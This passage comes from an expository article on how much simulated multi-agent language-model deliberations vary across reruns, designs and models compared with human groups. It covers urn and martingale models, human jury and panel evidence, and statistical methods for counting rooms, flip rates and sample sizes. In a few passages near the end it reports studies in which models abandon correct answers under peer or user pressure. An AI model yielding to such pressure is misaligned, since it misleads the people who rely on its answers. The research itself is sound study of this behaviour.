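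When a simulated Korean room moves from three agents on each side to five against one, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.37, about ten times the average decrease in human groups. The design explains part of this difference, because the agents had to pick one of two sides and started as divided as possible. Pressure to vote publicly can't explain it, because the agents voted in private, and deliberative polls also discourage a show of hands and don't ask for consensus.

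*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) matched people and agents more closely and found a similar result. It compared 100 human groups with simulated versions of the same groups, using one agent per participant. Both sets of groups worked on a card puzzle with a correct answer, and the same code scored them. The simulated groups improved modestly more than the human groups and reached full agreement far more often.

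Groups can still differ from one another when the members of each group agree. Ten groups could all reach unanimous verdicts, with six choosing one verdict and four the other. The pooled figures from the deliberative polls describe how each group changed and don't directly measure how far apart the groups ended.

### Order effects in professional philosophers

People's judgments can depend partly on the order in which they consider cases, even before they join a group. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups a series of moral cases in different orders. One set concerned the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing it as a means is not.

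The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected the others'. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. The principle someone gives as the reason for a judgment may therefore depend on the order of the cases, as the judgment itself may.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), by the same two researchers, found that time to reflect did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The study used the trolley problem, about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and a scenario that describes the same public-health outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. Philosophers were no less subject to the effects than other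 academics. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed the findings on order.

This is design sensitivity in humans, similar to that of the policy agents whose first opinions already depended on how the case was worded. But these philosophers answered alone, so the studies don't show whether a discussion among them would have corrected the effect or spread it.

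### The same people or different people

Variation between human groups is hard to compare with rerun variance because the groups have different members, while reruns of a simulation use the same personas.

A researcher who sees each citizens' panel meet only once can't tell whether panels disagree because their members differ or because the same panel would reach different verdicts at different meetings. Suppose that 60 percent of all panels drawn from some population would choose penalties over voluntary efforts. Two panels picked at random then disagree 48 percent of the time. If each panel would repeat its own verdict every time it met, the disagreement comes entirely from membership, and the human counterpart of rerun variance is zero. If membership makes no difference, any panel would choose penalties in 60 percent of its meetings, and two meetings of the same panel would disagree 48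 percent of the time.

If both kinds of panel exist, or anything in between, the average panel contradicts itself in at most 48 percent of pairs of meetings. A simulation with fixed personas therefore varies too much to be realistic if it changes its verdict more often than different human groups disagree on the same question. If it changes its verdict less often, the comparison with human groups doesn't show whether its variation is realistic.

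This test requires many human groups that deliberate on the same question as the simulation. Deliberative polls such as America in One Room, which had about 40 small groups, could supply them. A researcher could compare the spread of final opinions across those groups with the spread across simulated groups. The human groups were not fully independent, because they attended the same sessions with experts.

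Repeating a discussion with the same people is harder, since they remember what they decided. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, partly avoided this problem by giving an online jury a similar case and changing the pseudonyms its members saw, so the members did not realize they had deliberated together before.

Juries were as consistent as individuals, although Hu and colleagues had expected from earlier research on social influence that small differences early in a discussion would produce different judgments. The juries were consistent partly because discussion reinforced whatever majority existed at the start. When Hu and colleagues combined the members' views without deliberation, consistency fell.

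This is the closest human evidence to a rerun, but the second case was similar rather than identical to the first, so a changed judgment could be a reasonable response to a difference between them. Jurors could also remember their earlier arguments, which would make them more consistent, while a simulated agent starts each run with no memory of the last.

| Human evidence | Same people again? | Discussion? | Nearest quantity in a simulation |
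|---|---|---|---|
| Music and partisan worlds | No | No | Variation between runs with new personas |
| Small groups in deliberative polls | No | Yes | Variation between runs with new personas |
| Topic order in New Haven | No | Yes | Design sensitivity |
| Philosophers' moral judgments | No | No | Design sensitivity of a single agent |
| Reconvened online juries | Yes | Yes | Rerun variance, with a slightly changed case |

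For citizens' panels on public policy, the quantity that matches rerun variance remains mostly unobserved.

### Realistic variation or a shared defect

One reading of the human evidence is that variation between simulated runs is realistic. If six of ten real panels would reach one verdict and four the other, repeated runs of a faithful simulation should split in about the same proportion. A simulation that always returned the same verdict would hide real uncertainty from anyone trying to forecast a single meeting.

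But simulated runs that vary, as human groups do, are realistic only if they also favor each option about as often as human groups do. The Korean rooms fail this test even without reruns, because they chose cash support almost unanimously while the public was divided. A simulation could also match the human frequencies for the wrong reason. For example, rounding errors on a server might happen to change its verdict about as often as a change of members changes a human panel's.

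The other reading is that people and simulations share a defect. If the first ten participants can determine which party supports a policy, the final majority is weak evidence that the policy suits that party's values. Sharing this weakness with people doesn't make a simulation's verdict better supported. The philosophers' results strengthen this reading, since even trained people with time to reflect gave answers that depended on something irrelevant.

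The two readings apply to different questions, so both can be right. An experimenter who wants to predict what a particular panel will decide should try to reproduce human variation, including the part due to chance. One who wants to know what people would support after careful thought has reason to distrust chance variation in both human and simulated discussions.

Heather Gerken defended differences between juries as a form of diversity rather than a defect, an argument that Abramson (2014) discusses in *Second-Order Diversity Revisited*. Juries often reach different verdicts in cases that seem alike, which most people find troubling because it makes justice depend on chance. One possible benefit is that people in a minority sometimes get to decide. If 30 percent of the population holds a view, people with that view will be a majority on about 4 percent of randomly drawn juries of 12.

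Rerunning a simulation with the same personas can't provide that benefit, because every run includes the same views. An experimenter would have to draw new personas for each run from a pool that contains the minority's views in realistic proportions.

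## How interaction enlarges, preserves or removes differences between runs

Simulated policy committees diverged over 20 rounds, many Reddit debates settled on the first speaker's verdict, and most rooms of simulated Koreans ended at about the same position wherever they started. A simple model of agents that listen to one another can produce all three results, depending on how strongly the agents respond to what they hear and whether anything besides the discussion influences them.

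### Debate that changes nothing on average

In the model from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), each agent holds a positive weight for every possible answer. If its weights are 3 for a policy and 2 against, its belief in the policy is 3/5, or 60 percent. Before speaking, it draws a set of probabilities that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, then draws its answer using those probabilities. Averaged over both draws, its chance of speaking for the policy is 60 percent. All agents speak at once. Each agent then adds 1 to an answer's weight for every time it heard that answer, counting its own statement.

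The main result requires a symmetry condition: an agent's belief must equal the average belief of the agents it hears. Suppose the agent has total weight S and belief p, and hears n answers. On average, n·p of them favor the policy, so its expected new belief is

(S·p + n·p) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. For example, an agent with weights of 3 for and 2 against has a 60 percent belief. If it hears five answers from agents with the same belief, on average three will be for and two against, which brings its weights to 6 and 4, still 60 percent. In one round it might hear five in favor and rise to 80 percent, or none and fall to 30 percent, but over many runs these changes average out to zero.

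The condition holds if identical agents all hear one another, or if each agent hears only itself. It fails for an agent with a belief of 80 percent among agents who average 50 percent, because that agent tends to move toward the others. Choi and colleagues track belief in the correct answer, but their proof does not depend on the answer being correct, so the result also applies to an option on a policy question.

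Choi and colleagues compared debate with a simple vote on seven sets of test questions, using five copies of a small language model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote before any debate averaged 76.9 percent accuracy, and the best of nine debate set-ups averaged 73.8 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4 and 69.9 percent. They also report that the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round, as their mathematical model predicts.

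Arithmetic looks like an exception to the martingale model, in which debate does not change the agents' expected accuracy. Qwen's voting accuracy on arithmetic was 99 percent without debate and 67 percent after three rounds in which every agent saw all the answers. When the right answer loses a vote among five agents, at most two of them can have given it, so the agents' average accuracy after the debate was at most about 80 percent, and probably well below that. A single agent working alone scored 81 percent, so debate probably made the agents worse on average.

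### An urn with three balls for and two against

A constant average is of little use for predicting how any single run will end. The classic example is the Pólya urn, which Choi and colleagues mention as closely related to their model. The following numbers are illustrative and not fitted to any of the experiments.

A simple model of a deliberation is an urn that starts with three balls for a policy and two against. Each speech is a random draw, after which the ball is returned with another of the same kind. The added ball represents the speech's influence on later speakers. After one draw, the share of balls in favor is 4/6 with probability 0.6 and 3/6 with probability 0.4. The average share is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before the draw.

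Each run nevertheless settles on a share of its own. Over many runs, the long-run share follows a Beta(3,2) distribution, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The probability that it ends below one half is

4 × (1/2)³ − 3 × (1/2)⁴ = 5/16

So about 31 percent of runs end with a majority against the policy, although the average never moves.

If 101 agents vote independently, each with a 60 percent chance of voting for the policy, a majority votes against it in about 2 percent of runs. With 1,001 agents, this practically never happens. If the 101 votes are instead successive draws from the urn, a majority is against the policy in about 32 percent of runs, and adding more draws barely lowers that percentage.

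Choi and colleagues' agents speak simultaneously, so several balls go into the urn at once. This reduces the effect of chance because speakers in the same round can't copy one another. With six speakers per round, the long-run standard deviation is about 0.17 instead of 0.20.

Small changes to the urn produce very different patterns:

| Starting balls (for, against) | Added after each draw | Average final share in favor | Standard deviation | Runs with a final majority against |
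|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 200 | 1 of the drawn color | 0.6 | 0.02 | Almost none |
| 3, 2 | 1 of the drawn color | 0.6 | 0.20 | 31% |
| 3, 2 | 10 of the drawn color | 0.6 | 0.40 | 39% |
| 3, 2 | 1 of the drawn color and 1 against | 0 | 0 | All |

With 500 balls at the start, new speeches barely matter and every run keeps roughly its original split. When each draw adds ten balls, the first draw largely decides the outcome. GPT-4.1 was more responsive than this in the round-robin Reddit debates, where an earlier speaker's verdict multiplied its odds of giving the same verdict by 8.68. In an urn with three balls for and two against, a draw in favor would have to add about 23 balls to raise the odds that much.

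The extra ball against the policy in the last row represents a steady influence that doesn't depend on what anyone says. This influence eventually determines the outcome of every run, however small the initial share of balls against the policy, so the differences between runs disappear.

### Confidence, criticism and leaders

Several later papers try to break the symmetry so that debate moves agents toward correct answers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and give more weight to confident answers. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 for an answer and 2 against it, then receives six responses in favor and four against. If all responses count equally, the weights become 9 and 6, and the agent's belief in the answer stays at 60 percent. If those in favor count 0.8 each and those against count 0.5, the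 weights become 7.8 and 4, and its belief rises to 66 percent.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the correct answer rises if confident answers are more likely to be correct. They trained two small models to state their confidence and use it in this way. After training, debate beat a plain vote on all eight tests with Qwen2.5-7B and on seven of eight with Llama 3.1 8B, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. A policy question has no correct answer for confidence to track, so the same procedure would favor whichever side sounded more certain.

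They also tried making the opening answers more varied by drawing ten and keeping five that included as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of Qwen's debates that began with at least one correct answer from 79 to 91 percent. In the urn, this is like changing the starting balls but not the drawing rule. This selection makes rare opinions more common at the start than they are in the model's own answers, much as in the Korean experiment, where rooms had equal numbers from both sides.

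Agents may also judge the arguments for themselves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term for this "private critique" to Choi and colleagues' update:

expected new belief = p + δ / (S + C)

Here S is the agent's weight before the round, C is the weight the round adds, and δ measures how much more the critique favors the correct answer than the agent's existing belief does. If δ is 0, the belief is a martingale again.

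Because S grows with every round, later criticism counts for less. Take an agent with a starting weight of 5 that gains 6 per round, and suppose δ stays at 0.2. Its expected belief rises by 1.8 percentage points in the first round and by only about 5 points over five rounds. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike. Liu and colleagues estimate how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth:

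N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two agents' answers. At a correlation of 0.5, five agents are worth about 1.7 independent votes. This may explain why debate often helps for a round or two and then stops helping. If private critique reflects a model's political leanings instead of a correct answer, the same formula describes a drift toward those leanings.

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) have a leader agent answer alone and consult other agents, one at a time, only when its word probabilities suggest that it is unsure. They argue that debate helps when someone contributes a clearly correct answer that others can recognize, but does little on average when equally informed agents all talk to one another. Even then, they add, debate may change the variance of beliefs or the correlation between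 agents.

A leader can make a policy simulation depend more heavily on one agent, as the immigration committee depended on its Chair. The leader's influence corrects errors only if the leader can tell which contributions are better.

### A pull toward a default answer

An influence that acts on every agent in the same way can erase differences between runs. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) looked for such an influence by having three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. In each of five rounds, every agent saw its own last answer and one neighbor's, then gave new probabilities for the possible diseases.

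If agents did nothing but average their opinions, no disease could end up with a higher probability than the most confident agent gave it at the start. Yet the probability of the correct disease often rose above that level. Pokharel and Dantu therefore propose that each agent also moves toward a hidden "anchor", b:

new x = x − α(x − y) − β(x − b)

In this formula, x is the agent's current probability for a disease, y is its neighbor's, α is the strength of the neighbor's influence, and β is the strength of the anchor.

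If all agents in a room share the same anchor, the neighbors' influence cancels out in the room's average, and the gap between two rooms is multiplied by 1 − β each round. The average β for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.34. At that value, two rooms that start 100 points apart would be 29 points apart after three rounds and less than 2 after ten.

The evidence for such anchors depends on the model. Pokharel and Dantu fitted the formula to two runs of each case and used it to predict a third run. For Llama, it explained 44 percent of the variation in round-to-round changes, compared with about 5 percent for formulas without a hidden anchor. For Qwen3-32B, it did no better on average than the simpler formulas. For gpt-oss-20b, it predicted worse than assuming the same average change every time. These estimates are also rough, because each model had only ten diagnostic cases with three runs of each.

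Still, explaining the results from the Korean rooms requires some influence of this kind. In Choi and colleagues' model, beliefs are a martingale both for identical agents who all hear one another and for agents who hear only themselves. This could explain why debates and sealed monologues ended with almost the same average counts, but not the counts themselves. A martingale that starts with three agents on each side should average three at the end, whereas the rooms averaged anywhere from 0.05 to 5.95 agents on the first position. Hidden leanings in the opening answers can't explain this, because asking the question again left the rooms close to an even split.

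### Conventions that nobody chose

Chance and a shared tendency can both affect the same experiment. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a game in which they exchanged no arguments. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds but no information that it belonged to a larger group.

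Entire populations settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Different runs could settle on different letters, but some letters won much more often than others. The order of the list can't explain this, because the software shuffled the list for every agent each time.

In some cases the winner reflected a preference agents already had. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A in their first game, and the population always settled on A. But a bias could also arise from the interaction. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 70B agents picked M 50.8 percent of the time in their first game, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split over 10,000 trials. By the third game, they picked M 56.3 percent of the time.

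The difference came from how agents reacted to their past games. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match each time, chose M next in 84.8 percent of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed each time, chose Q next in only 45.1 percent. This is like starting an urn with equal numbers of two colors but adding slightly more balls after drawing one color than after drawing the other.

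Questioning agents one at a time before a discussion would not have revealed this bias. A unanimous group can also change its position. Llama 3.1 populations that began in full agreement on the weaker letter abandoned it without outside pressure.

The comparison with deliberation has limits. Ashery and colleagues used arbitrary letters and rewarded agents for matching, whereas citizens who discuss a policy have reasons to disagree and get no reward for giving in. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

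### Four patterns in the experiments

The experiments with simulated deliberations fall into four groups by what interaction did to the differences between runs:

| Pattern | Typical course | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging early differences | Runs start close together and drift apart | Policy committees |
| Locking in the first speaker | One speech decides the result, and little changes later | GPT-4.1 speaking after Claude in the Reddit debates |
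| Pulling rooms to one endpoint | Runs with different starts end alike | Korean rooms on six of seven questions |
| Preserving the starting split | Agents hardly change sides | Korean rooms in which a line restated each agent's position |

Enlarging differences between runs and locking them in both make the verdict depend on chance events early in a run. A committee that enlarges differences may still be corrected halfway through, but a debate that ends at the first agreement cannot be corrected after that.

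Agents may do more than copy a verdict when it locks in early. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, a retitled version of their Reddit study, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had another model label up to five values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. The overlap between the two sides' values rose by 30 to 60 percent in synchronous debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, compared with 6 to 17 percent in those that ended in deadlock. Agents that adopt a verdict thus tend to adopt some of the reasoning too, though perhaps only to justify a change they have already made.

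A difference can also disappear after it has grown. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai note that a committee's final decisions can converge across runs after its discussions have diverged.

### Why committees diverge and citizens' rooms converge

The most plausible reason is the choice of questions. Shimao and colleagues wrote options that were about equally attractive, whereas the personas already leaned heavily to one side on most of Jang and colleagues' questions. Peers made the largest difference on the one question that divided the personas. This fits a model in which chance matters most when the default leaning is weak, but the evidence comes from only one question.

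The effect of the number of rounds is less clear. The policy committees ran for 20 rounds and the Korean rooms for three, so small differences between runs had more time to grow in the committees. But any tendency that draws all runs toward the same outcome would also have had more time to remove those differences. Extending the Korean discussions to 20 rounds might therefore bring the rooms even closer together.

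More rounds don't add much spread in the simple urn either. With five speeches per round, the standard deviation rises 13 percent, from 0.173 after three rounds to 0.195 after 20. In the health committees on hosted models, the distance between runs grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5 over the same rounds. One possible reason is that balls stay in the urn forever, so each new one counts for less, while committee members saw only the last 15 arguments, so a new one always made up a sizable part of what they read. This can't be the whole explanation, because making the memory even shorter reduced the growth.

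Having three options instead of two also leaves more room for disagreement. Two committees choosing at random would disagree half the time with two options and two-thirds of the time with three. A third option could therefore make decisions vary more, but it would not by itself make the distance between runs grow.

The contrast may come partly from the measures. Shimao and colleagues compared individual runs with one another, while Jang and colleagues compared average endpoints across rooms with different starting majorities. Those averages can match even when individual rooms end differently. If half the rooms ended with six agents in favor and half with none, whatever their starting majority, the average would be three for every starting majority, yet two rooms chosen at random would reach opposite verdicts about half the time.

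For some Korean questions, the averages allow little of this hidden variation. The 20 balanced rooms on the environment and economic growth ended with an average of 5.70 agents for the environment, so at most one room can have ended with a majority for growth. On penalties and voluntary efforts, the average of 2.50 agents for penalties is much less informative, because anywhere from 0 to 12 of the 20 rooms could have ended with a majority for penalties.

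The two studies also used different models and instructions. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could run the health-financing case and the question about cash support under both procedures, several times from each starting majority. If the question matters most, then under either procedure the verdict should vary between runs on the health case, and nearly all the runs on cash support should end the same way.

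## Measuring the variation

Verdicts from different questions, models and procedures can differ for several reasons at once. To separate these reasons, an experimenter has to decide what counts as a different verdict, then measure how much verdicts vary across repeated runs of the same setup, and then measure how much more they vary when the question, model or procedure changes.

### Counting rooms instead of agents

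Researchers should set the rule for reading a verdict from a run before the first run. The rule has to cover runs that end in a tie, deadlock, a refusal or unusable output, because discarding them can change the result. When Cummins reanalyzed the study by Argyle and colleagues, only 53 of 66 configurations gave enough usable answers for the full comparison, because some returned refusals when prompted to predict a person's gender, age or race.

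Agents in the same room read the same transcript, so their votes are not independent. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about interacting copies of one model. The number of observations is therefore the number of rooms.

LLMRagent is a software package for running deliberation experiments with language models. In its tutorial *A deliberation experiment*, panels of three agents discuss a trial of the four-day week. One version of the panel includes a finance director fixated on costs, and the other includes a neutral personnel manager. Each version runs five times. The code first averages all 15 votes for each version and then counts the five decisions.

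Suppose every panel is unanimous, and four of five panels without the finance director adopt the trial, compared with one of five with the director. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The probability is 0.003 for the votes (12 of 15 against 3 of 15) and 0.21 for the decisions (4 of 5 against 1 of 5). The first figure is calculated as if the 30 votes were independent observations, although only ten discussions took place. Ecologists call this mistake pseudoreplication.

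### How often two runs disagree

The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that end in different verdicts. If each run has a probability p of ending in "yes", two runs disagree when the first ends in "yes" and the second in "no", or the reverse:

flip rate = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The flip rate is highest, at 50 percent, when p is 0.5. At a p of 0.9 it is still 18 percent, so even when a simulation picks the same option nine times out of ten, almost one pair of runs in five disagrees. With more than two options, the flip rate is 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the probability of option k. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a flip rate of 62 percent.

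An experimenter who has n runs, k of which ended in "yes", can count the disagreeing pairs directly:

estimated flip rate = 2k(n − k) / [n(n − 1)]

If ten runs split six to four, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, or 53 percent. The pairs all come from the same ten runs, so a margin of error that treats them as 45 independent observations would be too small.

### Separating chance from design

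If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p), half the flip rate. When runs come from several settings, each with its own probability pₛ, the law of total variance splits the variation in two:

total variance = average of pₛ(1 − pₛ) + variance of pₛ

The first part is rerun variance, which occurs within each setting. The second comes from differences between the settings. Suppose an experimenter tries four settings and knows their probabilities exactly:

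| Setting | p | Within: p(1 − p) | Between: (p − 0.55)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1225 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.0225 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2025 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.0875 |

The total variance is 0.16 + 0.0875 = 0.2475. About 35 percent of it comes from design, and more reruns would not remove that part. Two runs of the same setting disagree 32 percent of the time on average, compared with 55 percent for two runs of different settings.

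The 35 percent is an intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between groups. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting this correlation when an agent attempts the same set of tasks several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same law to test questions and points out that new answers to the same questions can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. A researcher drawing conclusions about policy simulations in general therefore needs more questions as well as more runs.

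In practice, the probabilities are estimates, so they vary by chance as well as by setting. With four settings and five runs each, plugging the observed shares into the formula would attribute about 47 percent of the variance in this example to design, instead of 35 percent. If all four settings had the same p, the formula would still attribute about 16 percent to design. This can be corrected by estimating the rerun variance and subtracting its contribution to the spread of the averages, which is roughly the rerun variance divided by the number of runs per setting.

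### Varying several parameters together

In a crossed design, the experimenter runs every combination of the chosen parameters. Two wordings, two speaking orders and two models make eight settings. Changing one parameter at a time takes fewer settings but misses interactions, in which the effect of one parameter depends on another. With the American voters, for example, reading other participants' answers brought GPT-5.1 closer to the human result but moved Gemini further away.

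The largest crossed experiment of this kind tested software agents, not deliberations. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave an agent four scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate the distances of galaxies. They varied the information in the prompt, the use of written reasoning, the instructions to check the answer, the time limit and the model. They ran each of the 432 combinations five times per task.

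On the three tasks with comparable scores, rerunning the same combination accounted for about 54 percent of the variance among genuine attempts. Including runs that had failed badly raised the figure to about 61 percent. More time made the small and medium models more likely to finish but lowered their scores, while it improved both for the large model. An experimenter who tested the time limit with only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

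A crossed design also shows where to spend a limited budget. If the settings are a random sample from a large pool, the variance of the overall average is

between-setting variance / S + rerun variance / (S × R)

for S settings with R runs each. With the variances from the example, 80 runs can give very different precision:

| Settings | Runs per setting | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
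| 1 | 80 | 30 points |
| 4 | 20 | 15 points |
| 16 | 5 | 9 points |
| 80 | 1 | 6 points |

Spreading the runs over many settings gives the most precise average, but with only one run per setting, the experimenter can't separate rerun variance from the effects of design. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore recommends running a small pilot study to estimate each source of variance, then calculating how precise various larger designs would be.

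The same calculation can treat models, wordings and reruns as separate sources of variance. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands language models recommend, uses it to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both.

### How many runs are enough

Identical verdicts from a small number of runs are weak evidence that a simulation is stable. If a simulation gives the other verdict with probability q, the probability that 20 runs all agree is (1 − q)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 0.14. Twenty identical verdicts are therefore compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a simulation that gives the other verdict in about one run in seven. Lowering this upper limit on q to 5 percent takes 59 identical verdicts.

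Estimating a divided verdict takes even more. The 95 percent margin of error for a probability p is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If p is near 0.6 and the experimenter wants a margin of 0.1, the number of runs is

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 93

Comparisons between settings are harder still, because both estimates are uncertain. With five runs per setting, the difference between four "yes" results and none is just significant (p = 0.048 in Fisher's exact test), but the difference between three and none is not. Even if one setting produced "yes" 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, five runs of each would give a significant result only about 74 percent of the time. With true rates of 80 and 20 percent, that falls to 38 percent. An experimenter needs about 97 runs per setting to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 60 percent from one of 40 percent.

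Common practice falls well short of this. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, the cheaper experiments have about three to ten runs per condition, and the multi-year economic forecasts have only one run each because repeating them would cost too much. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) is an exception. It uses 30 runs of a simulated technology forum that differ only in their seeds, and treats the differences between those runs as a result in their own right. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports on deliberations among five agents at temperature 0, chosen "for reproducibility", but hosted models still need reruns at that setting.

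A six-agent Korean run takes 42 calls to the model, so 93 runs take about 3,900 calls for one question and one setting. An experimenter who can't make that many calls can still report fewer runs, with a margin of error that reflects the small sample.

### Measured noise in other tasks

The most extensive measurements of rerun variance come from programming. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by software agents to fix 500 known problems in real code. They combined three models with two scaffolds (programs that let a model search files and run commands) and ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures.

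The share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. It varied at temperature 0 too, with standard deviations of up to 1.8 points. For one combination, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points when the temperature fell from 0.6 to 0, though ten runs at each temperature are too few to show that the increase was real. Temperature 0 mainly delayed the divergence between runs. For one agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 56 instead of token 5.

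To detect a true difference δ between two agents with 80 percent probability, when scores have a standard deviation σ between runs, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs and a difference of 1 point takes 36. The formula also applies to vote shares. If the final share in a simulated deliberation had a standard deviation of 20 points between runs, detecting a 10-point effect would take 63 runs per setting.

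Each score is an average over 500 problems, so the standard deviation of 1.5 points understates how much the outcomes on single problems vary. If the problems vary independently, a deviation of that size implies that the outcome on a single problem differs between two runs more than a fifth of the time. A policy simulation usually addresses one question, so its verdict is more like the outcome on one problem than like the average.

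The same caution applies to *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026), which tested how often a model gives up a correct answer after reading three other models' arguments for a wrong one. On 400 questions, the rates for three seeds were 75.75, 78.00 and 79.50 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. When a single user insisted on the wrong answer instead, the rate was 44 percent, and this gap of about 30 points is much too large to be explained by the choice of seed. The paper also mentions a gap of about 15 points between named and anonymous jurors, but its results for them are 75.75 and 81.00 percent, a difference of about 5 points that seed variation could much more easily explain.

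The seed in this study determined which wrong answer the jurors argued for, and the jurors' text was generated with greedy decoding. The 2-point variation therefore measures sensitivity to a design choice more than rerun variance. It also doesn't show that the outcomes of individual questions were stable. If chance alone decided each question in each run, with a 78 percent probability of giving way, the overall rate would also vary by about 2 points.

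Averages over even more cases vary less. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) compares ten seeds with 10,000 starting posts each, and the share of conversations with hedging varies by only 0.31 points across seeds.

Fewer studies report flip rates for single conversations. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user who talks with an AI assistant for five turns about a contested topic, such as abortion or a wealth tax in Brazil. Another model then judged whether the assistant ended up agreeing, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing to answer. When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, 31 pairs ended in different verdicts, a flip rate of 21 percent.

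Nogueira and colleagues changed the model that played the user in a separate sample of 300 conversation set-ups, and verdicts differed in about 27 percent of pairs. They conclude that the choice of model adds about 6 points to the disagreement that occurs anyway. But they measured that baseline disagreement on 148 pairs, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 15 to 28 percent, so the added disagreement could be close to zero or twice their estimate.

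An experimenter can check for this kind of confusion by making a change that can't affect the result. Chen (2026), in *CausalOdyssey*, did so with four agents that help diagnose rare diseases. Only one of them can change the ranking of possible diagnoses, while the others comment on it. Across 1,122 patients, removing the others still changed the share whose correct diagnosis ranked first by up to 2.4 percentage points. A reader who didn't know how the system worked would have attributed this change to the removed agents. In a deliberation study, the equivalent is to run one setting under two labels and compare the results as if the labels were different conditions.

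### Trying every defensible configuration

A multiverse analysis runs every combination of choices that a reasonable researcher might have made. Its results usually appear as a specification curve, a chart that arranges them from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one.

Cummins used this method to simulate 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on their feelings toward Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two was 0.26 among the real people. Across 252 configurations of the simulation, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong relationship in either direction. The average was 0.21, close to the human value, but few researchers would run that many configurations.

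Small changes to a configuration changed the result. One configuration of GPT-3.5 gave a correlation of 0.24 at temperature 1, but 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Some of this may be rerun variance, since Cummins ran each configuration once and a correlation among 85 people is imprecise. Rerun variance is a weaker explanation for the full range of correlations, which was equally wide among the 31 configurations at temperature 0.

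Picking the configuration that best matches human data is not a safe solution either. Cummins split the 85 people into two halves and chose the configuration that came closest in the first half, where its correlation was 0.169 and the human one was 0.165. In the second half, the same configuration gave −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357. In the reanalysis of Argyle and colleagues' study, however, which used 500 people, agreement with human patterns fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Calibration therefore needs a large human sample, which reduces the savings that make simulation attractive.

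Cummins recommends that researchers name the human benchmark and the criterion of success in advance, publish the results of all plausible configurations, and use separate data to choose a configuration and to test it. He warns against assuming that his results apply to simulations in which agents interact. The principle behind his recommendations does apply to them, and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for similar checks on social simulations generally.

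A deliberation requires choices that a questionnaire doesn't, such as the speaking format, the number of rounds and what agents can reread. With three options for each of six choices, there are 729 combinations, and running each one 93 times would take about 68,000 runs. A researcher can instead run a balanced sample of the combinations, but this will miss some interactions between choices.

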